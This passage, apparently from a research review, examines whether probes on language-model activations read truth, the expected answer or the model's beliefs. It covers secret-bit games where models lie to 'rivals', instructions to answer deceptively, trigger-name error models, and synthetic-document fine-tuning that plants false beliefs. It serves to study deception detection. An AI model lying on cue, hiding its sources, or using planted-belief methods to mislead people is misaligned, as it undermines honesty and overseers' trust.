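In *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems*, Schouten and Bloem (2025) say contrast-consistent search has the advantage of not assuming that the model agrees with human labels. They found that the confidence loss does more than prevent answers of 0.5. Removing it lowered average accuracy on statements about cities from 99% to 70%, while removing the consistency loss barely changed accuracy. The confidence loss pulls the probe toward directions along which the activations vary a lot, which helps to explain why the probe finds prominent distractors instead of truth.

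They replace the loss with a calculation that needs no random starting values. One version finds the direction $v$, of length 1, that makes

$$\sum_i (x_i^+ \cdot v)(x_i^- \cdot v)$$

as negative as possible, where $x_i^+$ and $x_i^-$ are the normalised activations for a pair. A pair that lands at 3 and −3 contributes −9, while a pair that lands on the same side counts against the direction. The calculation also ranks every other direction, so a researcher can see whether one clearly stands out.

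On a set of questions about causes and effects, two directions stood out. Schouten and Bloem looked at the examples with extreme scores and found that the first direction tracked whether an event was pleasant. They concluded that the second probably tracked truth, because it matched the correct answers 70% of the time. They could detect a problem with the data from the ranking, without labels, but they needed the correct answers to decide which direction tracked truth.

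Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use no probe. Their algorithm starts with a few random labels and searches for a full set that is logically consistent and in which the model can predict each label from the others. On TruthfulQA and a set of maths problems, training Llama models on these labels worked as well as training on the correct ones. This is an impressive way to get correct answers, but it is harder to interpret as evidence about belief, because a coherent set of labels could reflect the concept "true" or the concept "what a careful expert would say". The algorithm did no better than chance at recovering an undisclosed preference for poems that mentioned the sun, since nothing about the task made that preference prominent to the model. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) gives a theoretical account of such methods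 and describes the full training process as semi-supervised, although the search for coherent labels uses no supervision.

The method in *Polarity-Aware Probing for Quantifying Latent Alignment in Language Models* (Sadiekh, Ericheva and Agarwal, 2026) comes closer to scoring a probe without an answer key. It pairs a harmful statement, such as "Women are too emotional to lead", with a safe one, such as "Women are effective leaders in many fields". A contrast-consistent probe then scores each statement followed by "Yes" and by "No". Let $s^+$ and $s^-$ be the scores for the safe statement, and $t^+$ and $t^-$ those for the harmful one. The contradiction index is

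$$CI = s^+ t^+ + s^- t^-,$$

which is high if the probe accepts both statements or rejects both. Polar consistency is

$$PC = \pm\tfrac{1}{2}\left[(s^+ - t^-)^2 + (s^- - t^+)^2\right],$$

with a minus sign if the probe favours the safe statement on one answer and the harmful one on the other. A small positive value is best. Sadiekh and colleagues illustrate the two measures with invented scores.

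| What the probe accepts | $s^+$ | $s^-$ | $t^+$ | $t^-$ | PC | CI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The safe statement | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.89 | 0.001 | 0.17 |
| The harmful statement | 0.14 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.09 | 0.003 | 0.20 |
| Both | 0.74 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.46 | −0.21 | 0.74 |

A model that consistently accepted harmful stereotypes would score almost as well as one that consistently rejected them, so the measures don't penalise a probe for reporting objectionable beliefs. To check that the measures respond to meaning, Sadiekh and colleagues replaced "not" with the meaningless string "ttt". In the larger models, this changed PC by 0.274 and CI by 0.322 on average, far more than switching between negated and reworded pairs did.

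They conclude that the measures reflect knowledge encoded in the model. The control shows that "not" affects the probe, but it would also affect a probe that detected whether a sentence sounds offensive, and such a probe could get excellent scores on both measures. The choice of layers also reintroduces labels, because the analysis includes only layers where the probe separated safe from harmful statements with at least 62.5% accuracy. If a model accepted the harmful statement in half of the pairs, a probe that read the model's beliefs perfectly would score 50%, and the analysis would exclude it.

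Another way to judge a probe is by how its output changes with context. In *Truth-value judgment in language models*, Schouten, Bloem and colleagues (2024) placed premises before a statement and measured how the probe's score changed. A relevant premise should change the score, while random characters or an unrelated sentence should not. These checks need no truth labels, so a model with false beliefs could pass them. The probes generally responded to relevant premises, but irrelevant text often changed their scores too.

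Schouten and colleagues also shifted the model's activations for a premise along the probe's direction, and found evidence that this affected the score of the statement that followed. This is better evidence of belief than accuracy is, because it suggests that the model draws conclusions from the state the probe reads. But some of their statements described pictures the model had never seen, so the state could represent what the text supports rather than what the model itself accepts. They also acknowledge that a model's beliefs are difficult to separate from commonly held ones.

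## Experiments that separate truth from the expected answer

For most questions, the true answer is also the one the prompt calls for, the one the model gives and the one it believes. A probe trained on such questions could have learned to detect any of these. To find out which, researchers construct cases where truth and a rival label disagree and check which the probe's output matches. Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler did this for sentence polarity by adding negated sentences. Other experiments do it for the expected answer, which is the one that an instruction, a character or the surrounding text calls for.

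### A secret bit, an ally and a rival

*The Truth Was Never Gone* uses a game in which a model should tell the truth to an ally and lie to a rival. The system prompt gives the model a secret bit, as in "The access flag is currently set to 1." The user claims to be an ally or a rival and asks for the value. The prompt supplies a code for the reply, such as L for 0 and K for 1, and the code changes on every trial so that no letter has a fixed meaning. With this code and a secret bit of 1, the model should answer K to an ally and L to a rival.

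| Label | What it records | Ally | Rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | The secret bit | 1 | 1 |
| Prescribed answer | The value the game requires the model to report | 1 | 0 |
| Letter | The letter that expresses the prescribed answer | K | L |

Suppose a researcher trains a probe on ally trials, using the secret bit as the label. The prescribed answer matches the secret bit on every ally trial, so training a probe for the prescribed answer would give the same weights. This is aliasing, as with the two reporters in the vault example. The researcher can't tell which label the probe has learned, even by testing it on more ally trials, because the two labels agree on all of them. The changing code does prevent aliasing between the prescribed answer and the letter, since K means 1 on some ally trials and 0 on others.

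Rival trials separate truth from the prescribed answer, because there each is always the opposite of the other. It follows that a probe's two AUROCs on rival trials sum to one. Let $s_1$ be the probe's score on a random rival trial whose bit is 1, and $s_0$ its score on one whose bit is 0. Scored against truth, the AUROC is

$$A_{\text{truth}} = P(s_1 > s_0) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_1 = s_0).$$

Scored against the prescribed answer, the positive examples are the trials whose bit is 0, so

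$$A_{\text{prescribed}} = P(s_0 > s_1) + \tfrac{1}{2}P(s_0 = s_1).$$

Either $s_1$ is larger, $s_0$ is larger, or they are equal, so the two AUROCs add up to 1. For example, suppose a probe scores two trials with bit 1 at 0.2 and 0.4, and two trials with bit 0 at 0.3 and 0.9. The trial with bit 1 has the higher score in only one of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.25 for truth and 0.75 for the prescribed answer.

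This follows from the labels alone, so it holds for any model and any probe, and confirming it in an experiment checks only that the software works. But it changes how we should read a low score. A probe with an AUROC of 0.1 for truth has an AUROC of 0.9 for the prescribed answer. It ranks the trials by truth in reverse, whereas a probe with no information about truth would score about 0.5. The 0.1 alone is therefore not evidence that the model has hidden the truth or stopped representing it.

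### Training on both kinds of trial

One version of Gemma-2-9B in the study answered falsely on every rival trial. At the model's final layer, probes trained only on ally trials had an average AUROC for truth of 0.006 on rival trials, while probes trained on both ally and rival trials (mixed fitting) reached 1.000 on the same activations. A linear probe could therefore still read the secret bit, even though the ally-trained probes ranked it almost perfectly backwards.

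A mixed probe can't fit its training labels merely by combining the prescribed answer with the speaker's role. Let $x$ be the prescribed answer and let $r$ be 1 for a rival and 0 for an ally. A linear probe that used only these would have a score of the form $f(x, r) = ux + vr + b$. The secret bit is 1 in the cases $(1,0)$ and $(0,1)$, and 0 in the cases $(0,0)$ and $(1,1)$. But

$$f(1,0) + f(0,1) = u + v + 2b = f(0,0) + f(1,1),$$

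so the probe can't give positive scores to both cases in the first pair and negative scores to both in the second. It needs some further information from the activations. The study didn't keep the mixed probes' scores on new ally trials, though, so it doesn't directly confirm that they worked for both roles.

The ally-trained probe's readings were accurate in earlier layers but reversed after about the middle of the network, while the mixed probe was perfect from layer 4 of 42 onward. One explanation is that later layers mostly prepare the model's answer, and a probe trained on honest replies can easily track that answer instead of the truth. Since this model almost always gave the prescribed answer, the experiment can't show whether the probe had learned the answer the game required or the answer the model was about to output.

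A probe can still learn the right label despite aliasing. Versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B gave every rival the same answer, whatever the bit was. Their ally-trained probes scored 0.815 and 0.969 for truth on rival trials, although the training labels had the same ambiguity.

### Refitted and frozen probes

A researcher testing whether a change of prompt affects how a model represents truth can train a new probe for each prompt or use one frozen probe throughout. These methods gave very different results in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, which tested Llama-3.1-8B on 15 wordings of the rule about rivals. The frozen probe was trained on ally trials with one wording. On the other 14 wordings, its AUROC stayed between 0.875 and 1.000, while the AUROCs of the new probes ranged from 0.080 to 1.000.

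The largest gap came from a wording on which both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly. On the rival trials, the refitted probe scored 0.080 and the frozen one 0.986, so the two ranked the same activations in nearly opposite orders. Someone who saw only the refitted result might have mistakenly concluded that the wording made the model conceal the truth.

A frozen probe can do worse than a refitted one. In a harder version of the game, the model had to work out the bit by comparing two numbers. A mixed probe frozen from the original game fell to 0.282 on one version of Gemma, while refitted probes reached 1.000. A direction that works perfectly for bits stated in the prompt may therefore work poorly for bits the model infers.

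### The limits of the secret-bit game

The system prompt contains the bit in the main experiments, so a probe with perfect accuracy might only be reading a copy of the prompt. The harder version provides some evidence against this. Its prompt might give queue lengths of 74 and 21 items and define the bit as 1 if the first queue is shorter. In Gemma-2-9B, a mixed probe's accuracy was at chance through layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, which suggests that the model had to compute the bit before the probe could read it. But none of the models tested on this version lied reliably to rivals, so the study didn't reproduce its main result there.

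The mixed probes also had more training data, with 700 examples compared with only about 350 for the ally-trained probes, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Still, a shortage of data is unlikely to explain a score of 0.006, because too little data would normally make a probe noisy and bring its score closer to 0.5.

A more serious limit is that the mixed probe's direction may not be the belief that guides the model's answers. When the researcher pushed activations along it in the version of Gemma that always lied to rivals, at most 2 of 1,000 answers became truthful. In another experiment, on rival trials with a bit of 1, pushing along the mixed direction varied the share of truthful answers between 37% and 52%, while pushing along the ally-trained direction varied it between 16% and 93%. The mixed direction tracked truth better but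 had less influence on the model's answers. This evidence is weak, because adding the same push on every trial can simply make one answer more likely.

The prompt in the game also always gives the right value of the bit, and the model has every reason to accept it. Because the game has no case in which the prompt misleads the model, mixed fitting separates truth from the prescribed answer but not from what the model believes.

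### Errors switched on by a name

In an older experiment, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used more varied questions. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, they trained models to make systematic errors when the prompt contained the name "Bob" and to answer correctly when it contained "Alice". In one of their 12 datasets, Bob's rule was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so a model should call "37 + 15 = 62" true for Bob and false for Alice. Bob's errors in other datasets were more plausible, such as assuming that a region's largest city is its capital.

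Mallen and colleagues trained probes on prompts containing "Alice" and tested them on prompts containing "Bob". They measured how much of the correct answer a probe recovered by comparing its AUROC with a floor and a ceiling:

$$\text{share recovered} = \frac{A_{\text{probe}} - A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}} - A_{\text{floor}}}.$$

The floor is the AUROC of a probe trained to predict Bob's answers, and the ceiling is the AUROC of a probe trained on correct answers with Alice's name. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between them. When the researchers trained the probes on easy questions and tested them on hard ones, it recovered 75%, reaching an AUROC of 0.79 with a floor of 0.53 and a ceiling of 0.87.

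They recognised that a probe trained on Alice's prompts could have learned either the correct answer or the answer the model will give. Probes on middle layers usually favoured the correct answer, but those on later layers sometimes favoured Bob's. This resembles the pattern in Gemma. To choose a layer without looking at Bob's prompts, they took the earliest one whose AUROC was at least 95% as far above 0.5 as the best layer's.

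These results show that a model can output a wrong answer while its activations still carry the right one, but not that the probe corrected a false belief. The same model rejects the false sum when the name is Alice, so it may just have learned which answers to give when the name is Bob. In some datasets the prompt asks whether Bob *thinks* that a city is a capital, so an answer that is false about the city could be correct about Bob.

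Probes trained to predict Bob's answers on Bob's prompts also didn't follow the model's output when the researchers applied them to Alice's prompts. The models therefore seem to carry information about Bob's answer even when they are giving Alice's. If so, a signal that stays the same while the output changes isn't necessarily the model's belief, since the signal for Bob's answer also stays the same.

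### Instructions to give a false or fixed answer

Instructions can separate truth from output without extra training. Long, Fu and colleagues (2025), in *When Truthful Representations Flip Under Deceptive Instructions?*, told models to judge statements honestly, to judge them deceptively, or just to judge them. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct's accuracy on simple affirmative statements was 97% with the plain request and 10% with the instruction to deceive. Probes could predict the instructed answer in all three conditions.

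Long and colleagues take this as a sign that the model preserves the facts and reverses its answer at a late stage. But they trained a separate probe for each instruction. Under the deceptive instruction, the instructed answer is always the opposite of the truth, so a probe for one is a probe for the other with its sign reversed. The result shows that the activations carry information about truth, but a researcher would have to apply a single probe to both honest and deceptive prompts to learn whether it tracks the truth or the instructed answer.

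Kaiser and Enderby (2026), in *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Large Language Models*, tested whether models that deny being sentient believe their own denials. They trained their probes on questions with known answers, such as whether humans can get bruises. Each question appeared in the training data three times, once asked normally, once with an instruction always to answer "Yes", and once with an instruction always to answer "No". If the true answer to half the questions is "Yes", the model's output matches the truth in four of every six cases, and a probe that only followed the output would be wrong in the other two.

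When the researchers forced Qwen3-32b to answer "Yes" or "No" to questions about its own sentience, a logistic regression probe stayed fairly stable and continued to indicate that the model took itself not to be sentient. Two other probes trained on the same data largely followed the forced answer. One of them uses the difference between the average activations for "Yes" and "No" questions. When the instruction changed to "always answer Yes", this probe's probability that the model was sentient rose from about 0.15 to 0.79.

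A simplified example suggests why this can happen. Let the first number in an activation be 1 if the true answer is "Yes" and −1 if it is "No", and let the second be 2 if the model will output "Yes" and −2 if it will output "No". Across the three instructions, the average activation is $(1, \tfrac{2}{3})$ for "Yes" questions and $(-1, -\tfrac{2}{3})$ for "No" questions. The difference gives the weights $w = (2, \tfrac{4}{3})$. When the true answer is "Yes" but the model must say "No", the activation is $(1, -2)$ and the score is

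$$2 \times 1 + \tfrac{4}{3} \times (-2) = -\tfrac{2}{3},$$

so the probe says "No". Logistic regression could avoid the error by learning the weights $(1, 0)$. Mixed training data makes it possible to separate truth from output, but the training method also has to use the difference.

Kaiser and Enderby kept only training questions for which the model gave the correct answer a probability of at least one half. Because truth and belief agree on nearly all of these examples, the stable probe could have learned either. For the questions about sentience, it is more plausible than usual that the probe tracks belief, since a probe is unlikely to find evidence in the activations that settles whether the model is sentient. But it could also be tracking what people usually write about language models.

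### Characters and conversations

*Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (Lampinen, Li and colleagues, 2026) begins with a similar reversal. The researchers found a factuality direction in Gemma 3 using questions with no earlier conversation. They then told the model it was "opposite day" and gave it two examples of reversed answers. On new questions, false answers scored higher on this direction than true ones. They therefore added opposite-day prompts to the probe's training data, which is another case of mixed fitting.

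The new probe still reversed in other conversations. In one, the model played a spiritual teacher who described the power of chakras and eventually claimed to be a god. The probe's readings for general science questions stayed roughly the same, but its readings for questions about chakras inverted. The model's accuracy on those questions fell from 78% to 0%. Training the probe on opposite-day prompts had ruled out the possibility that it tracked the reversed answer, but not the possibility that it tracked the answer that suited the character.

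When the model's text alternated between two sides of an argument about machine consciousness, the readings switched with the side. Lampinen and colleagues interpret this as role-play rather than a change in what the model believes. That fits their finding that the readings changed much less after the model had written a science-fiction story. A belief could change at every turn, but it would then explain little about what the model does outside the conversation.

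Sturgeon and colleagues designed their role-play study so that the truth of the statements stays fixed while the character's opinion of them varies. For each of 15 characters, they wrote false statements that people of the period believed, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin, and false statements on the same topics that the character would have rejected. A perfect truth detector should classify both kinds as false, while a probe that tracks the character's opinion should classify only the first kind as true.

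The results were closer to what we would expect from a truth detector, or from a belief reader applied to a model that was only acting. With both prompting and ordinary fine-tuning, scores for the period beliefs dropped less than those for the matched falsehoods for every character. But fine-tuning Llama 3.3 70B raised the average score of the period beliefs by only 0.05, from about 0.38 to 0.43, on a scale from false to true. The probe apparently scored these outdated claims as partly true even before the model took on a character, perhaps because they sound plausible.

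The study's behavioural tests give independent evidence about belief, which most of the other designs lack. Within a character, the model was more likely to defend statements with higher probe scores when challenged. It defended about 7% of statements scoring one standard deviation below average and 27% of those scoring one standard deviation above. The correlation was weak (0.21 on average), but it appeared for 14 of the 15 characters.

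A more intensive method, which trains a model on a written account of the character's worldview and on the character's descriptions of itself, produced a different result. The model defended 62% of the period beliefs, reasoned from 70% of them, and became more likely to deny modern truths that the character would have rejected. The average probe score for the period beliefs rose by 0.124. A perfect truth detector's scores would not have changed, because the claims were still false. The rise was small compared with the change in behaviour, so the probe may have detected only part of a new belief, or the model may still have been playing the character, but more persistently.

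The contrast with the chakra conversation is hard to explain fully. Sturgeon and colleagues normally placed each statement in the user's turn, whereas Lampinen and colleagues read answers in the model's turn. But Sturgeon and colleagues got similar results when they moved their statements to the model's turn. The studies also used different models and set up their characters differently, and either difference could matter.

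### Premises in the prompt

The expected answer can also come from a sentence earlier in the text. Schouten and colleagues asked, for example, whether New York has its shortest day in December or June, after a premise about New York's being in the northern hemisphere. Let $p(h)$ be the probe's reading for an answer on its own, $p(h; q)$ its reading after a relevant premise, and $p(h; q')$ its reading after irrelevant text. Irrelevant text also moved their probes' readings, as the previous section noted, and they measured its effect relative to that of the premise:

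$$E = \left|\frac{p(h; q') - p(h)}{p(h; q) - p(h)}\right|.$$

Ideally $E$ would be 0. For probes trained on Llama-2-7b without any premises, it was often close to 1, meaning random characters or an unrelated sentence moved the reading about as much as a relevant premise. Training on text with premises lowered $E$. For the most accurate logistic regression probes on the science questions, it fell from 1.04 to 0.52 for random characters and from 0.90 to 0.58 for unrelated sentences.

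The researchers also marked some true premises as incorrect. If the probe's reading depends on what the text asserts, denying that New York is in the northern hemisphere should remove support for "December". If it depends on what the model has learned about New York, the denial should make no difference. One probe trained without premises gave a supported answer an average reading of 0.50 alone, 0.78 after the affirmed premise and 0.59 after the denied one. The denial removed most of that increase, so the reading depended more on the text than on what the model had presumably learned about New York. In the later layers of OLMo-7B, this dependence on the text was stronger in the version trained to follow instructions.

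Such a reading could still describe the model's reasoning correctly. People can work out what would follow from a premise without accepting it. Sutradhar and Roger (2026) found in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* that when an unmodified model went along with a false fact in its prompt, it almost always cited the prompt as the source, and its activations still represented the fact as false. A probe whose output changes with a premise may therefore be measuring what follows from the text, even when the model believes something else.

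### When the model itself is mistaken

In most of these experiments, we have most reason to attribute the true belief to the model. The secret bit is in the prompt, the model answers Alice correctly, and Kaiser and Enderby removed the training questions that their models got wrong. A truth detector and a belief reader would give the same outputs in all such cases, however much the model's answers varied. The designs can separate truth from what the model says or what a prompt prescribes, but they can separate it from belief only if researchers have independent evidence that the model is mistaken.

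*Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding* (Lu, 2026) comes closer to this condition. Lu had four models answer mathematics and film questions, then asked them separately whether each answer was correct. The useful cases were right answers that the model rejected and wrong answers that it endorsed. Truth and the model's judgment are opposites in these cases, so a probe's AUROCs for the two sum to one, as they do for truth and the prescribed answer on rival trials.

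A truth detector should give higher scores to the right answers that the model rejected. Instead, probes trained only on correctness labels gave higher scores to the wrong answers that the model endorsed, in all eight tests that moved a probe from one subject to the other. Lu's model of the activations suggests how this can happen. Suppose correctness contributes a signal of strength $a$ along one direction, and the model's judgment contributes a signal of strength $b$ at right angles to it. A probe that contrasts right answers the model endorsed with wrong answers it rejected will combine both signals. The average score of the wrong but endorsed answers then exceeds that of the right but rejected ones by

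$$4(b^2 - a^2).$$

A probe trained on labels of correctness still follows the model's judgment wherever the two conflict, if the signal for the judgment is stronger.

This result is better evidence that the probes read beliefs than a high score on questions the model gets right, but it doesn't establish that they read lasting beliefs. Lu kept only questions that a model had answered both correctly and incorrectly across eight attempts, so the models had no stable answer to them. A model's "Yes" when asked about its own answer may reflect a passing judgment, or a habit of approving what it has just written. Lu also kept only confident judgments and tested models with at most 14 billion parameters, so the pattern may not hold for uncertain judgments or larger models.

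A stronger test would use errors that the model repeats however it is prompted, defends when challenged and relies on when answering other questions. Such errors are hard to collect in large numbers, which is one reason researchers have tried planting them.

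## Experiments with deliberately planted false beliefs

Planting a false belief in a model is the most direct test of the misrepresentation condition, because researchers know in advance where the model's beliefs and the facts differ. In August 2022, for example, Kansas voters rejected an amendment that would have removed abortion protections from the state constitution. If researchers train a model until it believes that the amendment passed, a belief reader should classify "the amendment passed" as true, while a truth detector should classify it as false.

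The test works only if the model really has come to believe the falsehood.

| Probe's output for the planted falsehood | If the model believes it | If the model only repeats it |
|---|---|---|
| "True" | The probe follows belief | The probe follows something else, such as the model's answer |
| "False" | The probe follows the facts | Either kind of probe would do this |

To know which column applies, researchers need evidence about the model's belief that doesn't come from the probe.

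### From an invented story to a changed model

The main method for planting beliefs is synthetic-document fine-tuning, which trains a model on invented texts that take a false claim for granted. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, used it to plant the Kansas falsehood in Llama 3.3 70B:

1. They started with a description of a world in which the claim is true. In this world, the amendment passes by 52% to 48%, high rural turnout outweighs opposition in the suburbs, and a six-week abortion ban takes effect.
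2. A language model listed kinds of document that might mention these events, such as news articles and textbooks. It then proposed examples of each kind, wrote them and revised them. The result was 40,000 documents of about 500 tokens each.
3. The researchers put a short tag before each document and mixed in 40,000 ordinary web pages. Without these precautions, the trained model tended to mention the planted claim in unrelated conversations.
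4. They trained Llama to predict the text of the documents, much as in its original training.
5. They tested the model with questions and tasks that looked nothing like the documents.

The documents don't train the model to answer questions about the vote. The models that made errors for "Bob", by contrast, had been trained to give the same kind of answer that the researchers later tested.

The trained model answered questions about the vote by stating that the amendment had passed by 52% to 48%. It gave the same answer after a system prompt stating that its recent training had included something false and that it should rely on common sense. When the researchers showed it a text containing the planted result and asked what was wrong, it raised a minor point about whether the courts were still blocking the ban. Its replies also defended the result through several rounds of debate, citing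 the rural turnout. A model that had the false story only in its prompt gave the real result as soon as the researchers told it to rely on common sense.

### Four kinds of falsehood

Slocum and colleagues planted 24 falsehoods, usually one per model. Nine were egregious, such as the claim that gravity weakens with the cube of distance, and five were subtle, such as the claim that Roman concrete repairs itself by absorbing methane. Another five, including the Kansas result, concerned recent events covered by the model's original training data, and the last five concerned events after that data ended.

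The researchers compared synthetic documents with two other methods. One was prompting, for which Claude 4.5 Sonnet wrote 20 system prompts for each falsehood and the researchers kept the most convincing. The other, AlphaEdit, directly changes a model's weights to replace one association with another, such as linking cake baking with 450°F instead of 350°F.

Some behavioural tests measured whether the model used the planted claim without being reminded of it. For the cake falsehood, the researchers asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for commercial kitchens, and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget, which depends on how hot the ovens run. Other tests challenged the claim, as in the Kansas example. Another language model judged whether each response fitted the false story or the facts, and the researchers left out ambiguous responses.

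AlphaEdit did poorly throughout. Prompted models used the planted claims in related tasks but often abandoned them under pressure. Models trained on synthetic documents generally used the claims and kept them, except for some of the egregious ones. The model with the false law of gravity used it to solve physics problems, yet identified it as false when asked to criticise a text that stated it. Longer reasoning made little difference. With up to 1,200 tokens of reasoning, Qwen3-32B switched between accepting and rejecting the planted claim partway through in at most 10% of cases.

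The researchers also compared 40,000 varied documents with 40,000 paraphrases of a single description. The two worked about equally well when the researchers asked about the claim directly, but the paraphrases worked much less well on tests of its consequences. A model can evidently learn to state a claim without learning to reason from it, so direct questions alone are a poor test of whether a belief has been planted.

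Events after the training data ended are the least useful for separating truth from belief. The original model often treated the false versions as plausible already, and its training data contained nothing that contradicted them. A truth detector would have no evidence to detect, as with the perfect copy of the diamond. The Kansas vote is a better test because the original model had learned the real result.

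### Ordinary truth probes on planted falsehoods

For each planted falsehood, Slocum and colleagues trained an ordinary truth probe on 200 statements about unrelated topics, each correctly labeled true or false. They then completed two-option questions about the planted claim, once with the false answer and once with the correct one. They counted the belief as present only when the probe classified the false answer as true and the correct answer as false. Random guessing would produce this result a quarter of the time.

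After synthetic-document training, the probes usually reversed the two answers in this way, except on the most egregious falsehoods. We would expect this from a probe that tracks the model's beliefs rather than the truth. It is also some of the best evidence that a probe trained on known truths can detect a false belief, because the behavioural tests independently suggest that the model holds one.

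However, the probes also reversed the answers for most claims planted by prompting, and prompted models often dropped those claims when challenged. So the probes may track what a model currently accepts, whether or not it would keep accepting it. This would fit with another result. When the researchers added the system prompt about false training, the probes' readings fell more for the prompted models than for the models trained on documents, just as the models' answers did.

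Repetition is another possible explanation. After training on 40,000 documents, the model is familiar with the Kansas claim as well as believing it, so a direction that tracked "true or often asserted" would also respond to the claim. Another experiment by Slocum and colleagues suggests how to separate repetition from belief. They trained models on conversations that repeated a false claim, but included a statement that the claim was false and an instruction to pretend it was true. Once they removed the statement and instruction, the models no longer acted as if they believed the claim. If an ordinary probe classified the claim as false in such a model, repetition alone could not explain the probe's readings.

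Researchers could also probe claims that the documents never mention. The post *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* investigates whether training a model on the discovery of a new planet changes its confidence that astronomy textbooks will need updating. Such a change would be harder to explain as familiarity with particular sentences.

In a summary of their work, Slocum and colleagues reason in the other direction, from the probe's results to the model's beliefs. They take a high error rate on planted facts as a sign that the model believes them, and high accuracy as a sign that it "knows" the real facts. This assumes that the probe detects beliefs, which planted falsehoods can be used to test.

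### Probes trained to find the planted falsehoods

Planted falsehoods could resemble truths overall and still differ from them in some detectable way. To look for such a difference, Slocum and colleagues planted 20 falsehoods and 20 truths in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 topics on which they had planted nothing. They trained what they call adversarial probes on 59 of the 60 topics, with correct labels even for the planted falsehoods, and tested each probe on the topic left out.

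These labels penalise a probe for classifying as true any falsehood that the model believes, so training favours probes that detect some other feature distinguishing the planted falsehoods. Slocum and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfect adversarial probe therefore wouldn't show that the model disbelieved them.

The planted truths served as a control. They came from the same kind of synthetic document as the planted falsehoods, so a probe that detected only synthetic training would wrongly classify them as false. The researchers also trained probes without this control.

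| Kind of falsehood | Does the ordinary probe call it true? | Escaped the adversarial probe | Escaped without the planted truths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Events after the training data | Usually | All | All |
| Recent events before the cutoff | Usually | 3 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Subtle | Usually | None | None |
| Egregious | Not the most extreme ones | None | None |

The probes detected more of the recent falsehoods when the planted truths were not included as a control, which suggests that synthetic training leaves traces unrelated to truth. The three recent falsehoods that the probes missed with the control in place are the study's strongest cases of planted belief. However, this result shows only that a direction learned from the other 59 topics did not detect them, and a different direction or a nonlinear probe might.

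Slocum and colleagues compared an adversarial probe's direction with the features of a sparse autoencoder to see what the probe had learned. Some of the features that counted toward "false" responded to conspiracy theories and to mistakes about geography or history, as we would expect. Others responded to impossible "what if" scenarios, such as how long a snail would take to go around the moon. Some of the features that counted toward "true" responded to things that are normal, cautious or traditional.

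The last group probably reflects a flaw in the documents, which used words for surprise much more often than ordinary web text does. Asking the trained models whether they held any surprising beliefs often brought out the planted claim. The planted truths may not fully control for this, because the documents could present false claims as more surprising than true ones. A model can believe something surprising, so this kind of detection is weak evidence against belief. The "what if" features are more troubling, because a model that represented a planted claim as a hypothetical might be supposing it rather than believing it.

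### Planting a fact through the prompt

Synthetic-document fine-tuning normally requires a new training run for each falsehood. Sutradhar and Roger tried to replace these runs with a single one. They generated about 10,000 false facts and trained Qwen3-8B on documents about them, placing each document's fact in a marked slot in the prompt. They then put new facts in the slot to see whether the model would treat them as its own knowledge.

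One new fact was that Bill Gates founded Apple in 1995. When asked how old Apple was, the model wrote in its reasoning that it remembered this date, and it calculated the age from it. Sutradhar and Roger counted a response as showing belief only if it acted on the fact without citing the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, the rate of such responses rose from 0.09 for the original model to 0.65 after training on 100 facts and 0.86 after training on 10,000.

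They also looked for signs of doubt inside the model. Their method, the Jacobian lens, translates an activation into the words it makes more likely later in the model. Unlike a truth probe, the lens isn't trained on true and false statements. They counted how many of the top ten words meant something like "false" or "mistaken". The table gives the average count just after each model had read the fact.

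| Model | Fact in the slot | Words for falsity |
|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | That falsehood | 0.006 |
| Trained on documents about one falsehood | A different falsehood | 0.324 |
| Trained to accept the slot | True | 0.010 |
| Trained to accept the slot | False | 0.013 |

The model trained on one falsehood shows no sign of doubt about it but still registers other falsehoods as false, so its training didn't simply remove the signal. The result for the new method is harder to interpret. When Sutradhar and Roger put simple false statements in the prompt but outside the slot, the count for their trained models was 0.31 to 0.34, but it fell almost to zero when the same statements were in the slot. A belief about Apple shouldn't depend on where the sentence appears in the prompt. The training may have taught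 the model to accept whatever the slot contains, or only to suppress signs of doubt there.

The method also falls short in the behavioural tests. The model gave in to repeated challenges more often than models trained on a single falsehood, and it did worst on egregious claims and on events that happened after its training data was collected. It also often cited the prompt when it used a fact in a practical task. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the new facts, but it did so without citing the prompt no more than 20% of the time.

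Sutradhar and Roger reduced these citations with reinforcement learning that rewarded the model for acting on the fact and never mentioning the slot. But this trains the model on the same measure they use for belief, and they acknowledge that the model may only have learned to stop mentioning its source. They don't claim to have planted beliefs about the model's own situation, such as whether it is in a test.

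### Whether planting avoids the problem of finding beliefs

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, had hoped to plant a belief in a model and then take for granted that the model held it. They now think this doesn't work, because someone still has to check after training whether the model believes the claim, and the methods for checking are the same as for any other belief. This threatens a regress, in which we need planted beliefs to test our methods and those same methods to confirm the planted beliefs.

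We can avoid circularity with probes by confirming the belief with behavioural tests alone. Planting makes these tests easier to interpret because researchers can compare the same model before and after training, and can plant claims with details that the model could hardly have got elsewhere. If it mentions a planted 52% to 48% vote in an unrelated task, we know where the figure came from. Smith and colleagues hold that a system has a belief to the extent that attributing it helps us predict what the system does. On that view, success across many behavioural tests is the right kind of evidence, although researchers must collect it separately for each planted claim.

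Agreement among several measures can make the case stronger, but how much stronger depends on whether they are independent. Suppose we start with even odds that the planting worked. Each of three tests gives a positive result 90% of the time if the model believes the claim and 30% of the time if it doesn't. If the tests are independent, three positive results multiply the odds by

$$\left(\frac{0.9}{0.3}\right)^3 = 27,$$

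which raises the probability of belief to 96%. If all three tests really respond to the same thing, they count as one, and the probability is only 75%.

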